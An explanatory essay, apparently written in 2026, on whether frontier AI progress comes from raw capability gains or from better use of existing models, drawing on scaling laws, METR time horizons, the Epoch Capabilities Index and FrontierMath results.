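# Will progress in frontier AI models come from raw capability jumps or from better use of existing capability?

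## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series are well-known examples. Developers release new models every few months, and forecasters disagree about where the next gains will come from. Some expect further leaps in the problems a model can solve. Others expect those leaps to shrink, and gains to come instead from longer coding runs, better tools and fewer false statements. A third view, compatible with either, is that small gains multiply until they matter a great deal.

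Successive AI models can appear to stall on one test while improving quickly on another. Lee (2026) gives an example in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) got 90.2%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the 88.7% of GPT-4o a year earlier. Every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%. Over roughly the same period, the best models became able to finish much longer coding jobs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) could finish jobs that take a human programmer about 40 minutes. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) was about 12 hours, an eighteenfold increase.

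Some of the contrast arises because MMLU scores had almost no room left to rise. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. But a milder version of the puzzle appears on tests that did have room. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, report that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in October 2025. Between January and August 2025, the length of software task that the best systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

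### How developers make and run a frontier model

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model predicts what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and acts. Much of it is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

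The checker can compare answers to a maths problem and run tests on a program, which is why reinforcement learning has helped most with maths and coding. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

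A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but a user can still get more out of them. One way is to use more inference compute, the computing power used while the model works. Many current models write out intermediate working before they answer, and more compute lets them try more approaches and catch more mistakes. Another way is to use a better harness (many papers say "scaffold"), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as systems that break a large project into tasks small enough for a model to handle. A coding harness typically passes the model some files, runs the code it writes, returns any error messages, and repeats.

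### Where a gain comes from, and whether gains shrink

Raw capability is what a model can do on a hard, self-contained problem with a fixed, simple harness and a fixed budget. Better use means getting more from the same model through tools, longer runs, checking, memory or skilled users. In principle, an experiment can separate the two by changing either the model or the way it is used while holding the other fixed, so that any difference in results comes from whichever one changed.

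The source of a gain is separate from the shape of its returns, which can diminish or compound. Returns diminish when each further unit of input produces a smaller improvement on a stated measure. Gains compound when they multiply, either across the steps of a long task or from one generation of models to the next. Better models and better harnesses can each produce either shape, although people in the debate often assume that a better model means a leap and a better harness means a minor refinement.

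*Better model, diminishing returns.* Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a single capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and compared it with the computing power used in training. They expect the score to rise with the logarithm of compute among models that share a training recipe. On their average estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate is based on three families of Meta's Llama models whose results differ a good deal, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

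*Better model, compounding gains.* A model that speeds up AI research helps its developer build a stronger successor, which can then speed up research further. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. One year of faster growth could be the start of compounding or a single step up. Outsiders cannot easily check the finding because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

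Allowing a model more intermediate working is one form of better use, and it can have diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, at several allowances for this working. The model got 22% right with none, 47% with 16,000 tokens (word fragments), 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. The first 16,000 tokens added 25 percentage points, and the last 32,000 added five.

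Better use of an existing model can produce gains that compound over a long task. If a harness runs a project's tests after every edit and returns any failures to the model, fewer mistakes survive even though the model is unchanged. One surviving mistake can ruin everything built on it, so halving the rate of uncaught errors roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take at the same overall chance of success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives reason to think this matters in practice, observing that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps require.

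### Why the line between model and use is blurred

Developers increasingly build models together with the systems that use them, which violates an assumption of the experiment that separates model from use. A developer can put a model inside a coding harness during post-training, set it projects that take many steps, and reward it when the final tests pass. This can teach the model to recover from a failed test or keep to a plan. The gain counts as an improvement in the model because its parameters have changed. But the user notices a longer coding run, and the same model may do no better on a hard, self-contained maths problem.

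Such a gain fits neither definition well. It is not raw capability in the narrow sense, but it is not better use either, because the model itself has improved. Two forecasters who agree on every fact can therefore classify it differently. Such gains are also important. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure of task length, attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are hard to classify for a similar reason. The extra tokens count as better use, but they help only because training taught the model to use them well.

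### Two yardsticks: time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays experts to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and scores the results. Finally it fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has this form:

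P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. If the horizon doubles, the agent does as well as before on tasks twice as long.

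The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not, as is often assumed, how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee. The 50% in a 50% horizon is a success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also chooses a harness to suit the model, so a horizon measures the model and harness together.

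The estimates become imprecise when a model solves the hardest tasks in the set. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. However, a systematic error in those timings as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

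The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, using the method of Ho and colleagues:

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if its questions are all about equally hard. A computer fits all these values together. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

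Epoch AI set the ECI's scale arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single point means nothing alone, but the scale is linear, so a ten-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The ECI does not measure raw capability alone, because many of the benchmark scores behind it come from outside sources that used different harnesses. Ho and colleagues also found that a single score does not capture specialisation, since some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall scores predicted.

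### How the scale changes the picture

The two formulas are nearly the same, except that the time horizon has log h where the ECI has C. A steady rise in the ECI and an exponential rise in the time horizon can therefore describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of the horizon closely (R² = 0.85). By Epoch's rule of thumb, the 20-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would equal four doublings of the time horizon, or tasks 16 times as long. Because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary, the rise from 130 to 150 can't be read as a 15% improvement.

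Percentage scores distort in another way. These are Epoch AI's figures for two OpenAI models released four months apart, both run at their high reasoning setting. FrontierMath is a much harder set of maths problems.

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME, answers right | 84% | 91% | up by a twelfth |
| OTIS Mock AIME, answers wrong | 16% | 9% | down by nearly half |
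| FrontierMath, answers right | 10% | 27% | nearly tripled |
| ECI | 144.3 | 149.6 | up about 5 points |

The S-curve explains much of this. If p is the share of answers a model gets right, a small gain in capability raises p at a rate of α × p × (1 − p). That rate is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.09α at 90%, so the same small improvement raises the score almost three times as much at 50% as at 90%. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the general point that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to models near that level.

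Whether returns to compute diminish also depends on the axis. Ho and colleagues' fits imply that the horizon grows as training compute to the power of about 0.62. Ten times the compute then adds the same fixed amount to capability every time, but multiplies the horizon by about four. Starting from one hour, the first factor of ten adds about three hours and the next adds about thirteen. Per unit of compute, returns diminish on both measures. Per factor of ten, they are flat on one and growing on the other. (The two fits use different sets of models, so the exponent is only illustrative.)

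No scale is obviously the right one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same increase in heat, so claims of "exponential" progress or of "hitting the wall" depend on the choice of axis. Some evidence suggests that even METR's doublings are unequal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks become hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A claim of diminishing returns can be tested only if both the input and the measure are specified.

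### Who has a stake

Forecasters rely heavily on these scales. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this claim in *Against the METR graph* and disputes it, partly because the tasks are so artificial. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

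Developers have to decide how much to spend on new models and how much on the software around them, and investors have to decide whether to fund that work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that METR's curve keeps rising. The source of a gain matters most to regulators. Bengio and colleagues point out that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, and a rule that identifies risky models by training-run size would miss such gains.

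## The case that raw gains are shrinking and better use will carry progress

Proponents of this view usually argue that a model's prediction errors fall only slowly as developers add training compute, that developers are running out of new text to train on, and that each further increase in scale costs far more than the last. They add that users notice less difference between releases than benchmark scores suggest. They conclude that future gains will come mainly from post-training, tools and reliability.

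Executives at OpenAI and Microsoft expect better use to carry progress for a different reason. They think raw capability is still rising and people have fallen behind in using it.

### How the view spread

After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, AI developers kept training larger models on more text. In November 2024, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that gains from scale were levelling off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called the hope of reaching human-level AI through continued scaling "just a fantasy". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the rate of improvement pointed to human-level AI by 2026 or 2027.

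Ilya Sutskever's change of tone carried particular weight because he co-founded OpenAI and was perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling. He told Reuters that "everyone is looking for the next thing". Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl quoted him in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024). They described a new conventional wisdom that extra inference compute would take over from larger models, but thought it was too early to declare scaling dead. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, attributed the change of mood to the lack of a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4.

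Two releases in 2025 strengthened the doubts. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, got a lukewarm reception in February. That month Marcus argued in a Fortune column that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. After GPT-5 followed in August, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport judged it slightly better than earlier models for some purposes and worse for others in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Within days of GPT-5's release, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

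Newport argued that pretraining had produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 but then began to yield smaller gains, so companies turned to post-training in autumn 2024. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it. Post-training could raise scores on particular tasks, but he did not expect it to produce the large general leaps that company heads were promising.

Sutskever gave his fullest account in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the age of research was now returning, "just with big computers". A year earlier he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s, so the dates are approximate. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make models different, but not to transform everything.

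Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) relays her main examples of smaller models beating larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

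These comparisons show that a better training recipe can outweigh size, but not that size has stopped helping. The small models are newer, and a large model trained with the newer recipe might do better still. Parameter counts also exaggerate the saving in compute, because developers have been training smaller models for longer, as Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed out.

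Hooker's view was still unusual among investors. In *Scaling Law Skepticism*, the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives took an interest in her essay partly because the newsletter had come across hardly any committed sceptics of scaling.

### Error falls slowly as compute rises

The clearest numbers behind the argument come from a paper that helped persuade developers to scale in the first place. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models, most of them with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss on text held back from training. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. When the researchers divided compute well between model size and data, loss followed a power law:

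L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for model size and for data when the other inputs were plentiful.

| Input | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve loss |
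|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training text | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, well divided | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

If a model starts with a loss of 3, ten times the compute lowers it to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38 and a thousand times to 2.12. The third tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the first and uses a hundred times as much additional compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes Kaplan's exponents as showing diminishing returns.

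The exact exponents describe the models and text of 2020 and shouldn't be used to forecast a training run today. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, although they noted it must flatten before loss reaches zero. Text contains things no reader could predict, such as a stranger's phone number.

Even if the law still holds, loss is a poor guide to usefulness, partly because how large an improvement looks depends on the scale used. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%, since e^−3 is about 0.05. At a loss of 2.67, the probability is about 6.9%. The same improvement makes a passage of 100 tokens roughly 10^14 times more probable, but neither figure measures what the model can do for its users.

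Loss also averages over every token. Most tokens in a proof are routine, but whether the proof is correct may depend on a few symbols. A model could get much better at predicting those symbols while its loss barely changed.

GPT-3 is the standard example of a modest measured gain with large effects. It was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, but by Kaplan's exponent for parameters, that increase would cut loss by only about 30%. Gwern, an independent writer who became a prominent defender of scaling, recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many readers scoffed at the cost of a model that had raised benchmark scores only moderately. But its text was plainly better than GPT-2's and showed signs of capturing concepts that GPT-2 had missed, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes. Gwern admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he too was surprised that the benefits continued.

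One success doesn't establish that the next cut in loss will be as valuable. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate the claim that error falls as a power law from the claim that new abilities emerge as it falls. Researchers can test the first claim but not the second, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. So neither sceptics nor optimists can use a small cut in loss to predict how much ability will improve.

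### Text and money run short

Kaplan's results also show why a shortage of text would matter. If developers enlarge a model without adding data, its loss approaches a floor that depends only on the dataset, and halving that floor would take about 1,500 times as much text. This seemed a distant problem in 2020, because the most efficient way to use ten times the compute needed only about 1.9 times as much text. Developers then moved towards training smaller models for longer, which uses up text sooner.

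"The data is very clearly finite," Sutskever told Patel. Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal AI company Spellbook, told AFP in 2024 that scaling on language data alone would hit a wall. Money is also a constraint. If the price of compute stayed fixed, each 11% cut in loss would require ten times the spending, so a developer who spent $100 million on one run would have to spend $1 billion on the next and $10 billion on the one after. Cheaper chips and better algorithms slow that growth in cost but do not eliminate it.

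Reinforcement learning is the best answer to the shortage of text, because the model's own attempts at problems supply much of the training material. Sutskever thought that companies might already be using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, although he was relying on what people said on Twitter. He also said that each long attempt teaches the model relatively little. The method also needs a way to check the model's attempts. AI as Normal Technology predicted that self-play, a related method in which a system learns from its own attempts, would rarely produce large gains outside games, though code generation might be an exception.

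Funding for AI had not run out by early 2026. The 2024 AFP story cited OpenAI's recent $6.6 billion fundraising to show how much money was involved. By January 2026, according to Dubach, the largest data-centre companies were committing another $500 billion. This shows that investors were willing to pay for more compute, but not that it was worth the price.

### Users notice less than benchmarks show

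Newport quotes Marcus as saying that he didn't hear many companies call the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones, even though the newer models did better on benchmarks. Sutskever also found it hard to reconcile models' high scores on difficult tests with their failures in use. He described a user asking a model to fix a bug, and the model introducing a second one. When the user complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

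His preferred explanation is that companies choose their reinforcement-learning problems partly with benchmarks in mind, and that models generalise poorly from those problems to other work. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours. If he is right, a model's score can rise because it has had more practice on similar problems, while it improves much less at other work. Diaz and Madaio (2023) raise a broader concern in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that the metrics behind scaling laws may not match what different groups of people value in a model.

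Users' impressions can understate a new model's gains because users may not be trying anything the older model couldn't do. Someone who asks for help with an email will see little difference between two models that can both write it. According to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), 14% of monthly active users on paid ChatGPT Enterprise accounts had never used reasoning, the feature behind much of the improvement since late 2024.

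Frequent releases also make each step look smaller. OpenAI had already released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a person who had used o3 saw only the last part of the improvement, about five points on the ECI, or roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Users do sometimes notice improvements. In July 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable "represent jumps over previous models", as Platformer reported in *OpenAI's big launch*. Like most of the complaints about GPT-5, this is one expert's impression.

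### Slower pretraining does not by itself favour better use

Even if Newport is right that larger pretraining runs now add little that users can notice, gains could still come from the models themselves rather than from better use. The post-training he describes also improves the model, though more narrowly than the leap to GPT-4 did. His argument supports a prediction about pretraining more strongly than one about models in general.

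Sutskever starts from similar premises but argues for better training methods. One example he gives is a value function, a component that estimates partway through a task how well the attempt is going. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach learns nothing until a checker scores its final answer. With a good value function, it could learn from the mistake as soon as the approach looked unpromising. If such methods worked, they would make training more efficient and could start a new run of gains in raw capability.

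Marcus makes a more direct case for the system around the model in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026 after METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do software tasks about 16 hours long. He thought that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, automatic checking and harnesses, and that these would help most in coding and maths, where software can verify an answer. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

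### Capability overhang, or why some expect both

Marcus, Newport and Yann LeCun are all sceptical of the industry's claims, but their predictions differ somewhat. Newport suggested that AI might not improve much for a while. Marcus doubts that scaling language models can make them reliable or produce general intelligence. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level AI, but they could still improve for years even if he is right.

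The other group speaks of a "capability overhang", a term OpenAI has used for two different gaps. *Ending the Capability Overhang* uses it for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users are using them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture. More use closes the first gap by definition, but it closes the second only if it produces value.

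Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote at the end of 2025 of a "model overhang", in which capabilities advance faster than people can turn them into real-world impact, Storyboard18 reported. He predicted that developers would shift in 2026 from single models to systems that coordinate several models and manage their memory and access to tools, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in remarks the company published that today's models are "more capable than the things we're using them for". In January 2026, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that "Raw intelligence won't be enough".

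These executives' arguments don't depend on a plateau in capability. OpenAI states in the same report that progress doesn't appear to be slowing, and Simo promised models that would get better at coding and other professional work during the year. In Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, Scott called the scaling trend durable. An overhang grows fastest when capability leaps ahead and users are slow to adapt, and a plateau would give users a chance to catch up.

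OpenAI's evidence is the number of reasoning tokens ChatGPT uses for each person's requests. Among Plus subscribers, a power user (95th percentile) uses seven times as many as the median user. Comparing people on the same plan is sensible because it removes differences in what they have paid to access. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many tokens as the typical Plus subscriber.

The comparison still measures effort rather than benefit. Some people ask harder questions because their jobs require it, and a median user who copied a power user's habits might gain nothing. OpenAI admits that the measure is an imperfect proxy and doesn't capture the most the tools can do. It also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But the workers estimated their own savings, and those whose work best suited the features may have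 adopted them first.

OpenAI also profits when people use its products more. An article in heise online, *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, called the report partly advertising and objected that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, thinks that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks a clear fit with what most people need. On this reading, ChatGPT is missing whatever capability would make it worth using every day, and its unused ability at competition maths would matter little.

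Later data from OpenAI did little to settle the matter. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) highlighted a table in new OpenAI research that showed no statistically significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees used AI. The revenue figures dated from before those employees started using ChatGPT, so the table can't show whether heavier use raises revenue.

### How the predictions had fared by October 2026

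Newport was more accurate about the source of gains than about their size. Much of the progress after his essay came from post-training, and Bengio and colleagues found that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. But he expected improvements to be incremental, and METR's estimate of the best time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 within six months. Scores on several difficult benchmarks also jumped in 2026. Newport could reply that he meant practical usefulness, for which the evidence is thinner, and that he qualified his claim with "at least for now". But he suggested that AI might be about as good as it was going to be for a while, and in software work the next year showed otherwise.

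Marcus correctly expected GPT-5 to disappoint people, but an earlier warning in his post on the limits of scaling was less accurate. He suggested that there might not be enough compute in the world to make further scaling feasible, and cited a manuscript which estimated that mastering the BIG-bench test collection through scale would take over a quarter of the electricity the US consumes in a year. Developers have since moved on to much harder tests using far less power than that. However, the estimate assumed scaling alone, and developers had also found more efficient methods.

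Marcus's central claim, that pure scaling won't produce AGI, is harder to test. No leading developer now relies on pretraining alone, and neither AGI nor rapid progress achieved through reinforcement learning or tools would refute it. Marcus says his well-known line about deep learning "hitting a wall" was always about pure scaling, which is a fair reading of his essay. He has made one forecast that is easy to check. In the May 2026 post, he guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance jobs done online. A published score of 20% or more would prove that guess wrong, whatever combination of model and tools achieved it.

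*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that self-play would produce gains mainly in a few suitable domains. That has held up reasonably well, since reinforcement learning has helped most with maths and coding. But those domains have turned out to be large and valuable, so gains limited to a few domains can still matter a great deal.

There is no clear way to test Sutskever's claim about a hundredfold increase in scale, because developers rarely publish the compute behind their models and they change methods and scale at the same time. LeCun said at Davos in January 2025 that within five years no sensible person would use the current kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. Such models were still central to the leading systems in October 2026, but his forecast runs until early 2030. Hooker set no date. Dubach concluded that she would turn out to be either early or very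 publicly wrong, and by October 2026 it was still unclear which.

Among the overhang predictions, Nadella's predicted shift from models to systems describes much of 2026, when harnesses and teams of agents became central to coding products. New models also improved sharply in those months, so the shift did not show that models had become less important. Simo had made closing the gap between capability and use OpenAI's task for the year, but in August OpenAI was still describing a gap, with companies that used AI heavily pulling ahead of the rest.

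## The case that leaps in raw capability continue

People who expect further leaps point to problems that no earlier model could solve. They think larger training runs and reinforcement learning keep producing models that do better on hard, self-contained problems, even when the harness and budget stay the same. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

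Announcements can't show whether an improvement came from the model or from its harness, the system around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best evidence for continuing leaps comes from tests that give every model the same harness and the same limits.

### From 6% to 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4

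Expert mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the hardest tier, had 50 problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a test procedure that comes close to measuring raw capability. Every model gets the same prompt, can run Python code, and may use up to a million tokens on a problem. It must then submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula.

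On the day FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is three of the 48 problems Epoch kept private. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to figures that Vellum, a software company, copied from OpenAI's announcement. The private set had 41 problems by then, so Astra missed one. The table lists the scores beside each model's ECI.

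| Model | Release | ECI | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 146.4 | 6% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 38% | original |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 98% | corrected |

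The biggest rise in the table, from 38% to 88%, coincides with a change in the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven. If those 19 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would be about 60% of the problems without errors. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, infers from the higher scores after the correction that the errors had penalised right answers. But a rise from about 60% to 98% in six months would still be large.

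According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI also increased the test's token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Epoch reran only a selection of recent, strong models, so the earliest scores may understate what the older models could do.

Even without these changes, steady progress could explain the scores. Under the S-curve behind the ECI, the odds of solving a private problem were 1 to 15 for o4-mini and 40 to 1 for Astra, which is 600 times higher. The two models are about 21 ECI points apart, so if the odds rose by 36% with every point, the score would go from 6% to 98% without a leap. The comparison is partly circular, because maths benchmarks feed into the ECI, but it shows how steady improvement can look like a breakthrough on one test.

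### Did the models train on the test?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, so it could in principle have trained on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Training on the problems would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI had never seen.

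Astra's score is too high for memorised solutions to explain. Even if all seven removed problems came from the group hidden from OpenAI, 13 hidden problems would remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 private problems, even though Anthropic had no special access to any of them.

Astra's score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, gives more cause for suspicion. Astra scored 100% on the original test but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's figures by the Italian company noze. Some of the fall may come from harder questions, so it doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, but the 100% is still a poor guide to how Astra would do against new software.

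### Would more attempts with an older model have been enough?

Epoch AI tested whether older models already had the ability and just needed more attempts to show it. It ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times at the medium reasoning setting. Each extra run solved fewer new problems, and the total appeared to level off below 50%. Epoch's runs of all models combined had solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that running those models endlessly would not bring the total to 70%.

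This seems to show that the higher scores of 2026 required better models, though flaws in the test suggest another explanation for part of the apparent ceiling. Epoch ran the experiment before it corrected the test, and about 57% of the original problems needed no correction. Models had solved the same share, but this may be a coincidence, since some faulty problems may still have been solvable. GPT-5's own ceiling is stronger evidence that higher scores required better models, because other models had solved problems that GPT-5 missed in all 32 runs.

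### Open problems with a fixed budget

Epoch's newer benchmark avoids the danger of memorised answers because nobody knew the answers when Epoch built it. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 unsolved ones for it that he considered difficult and important. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

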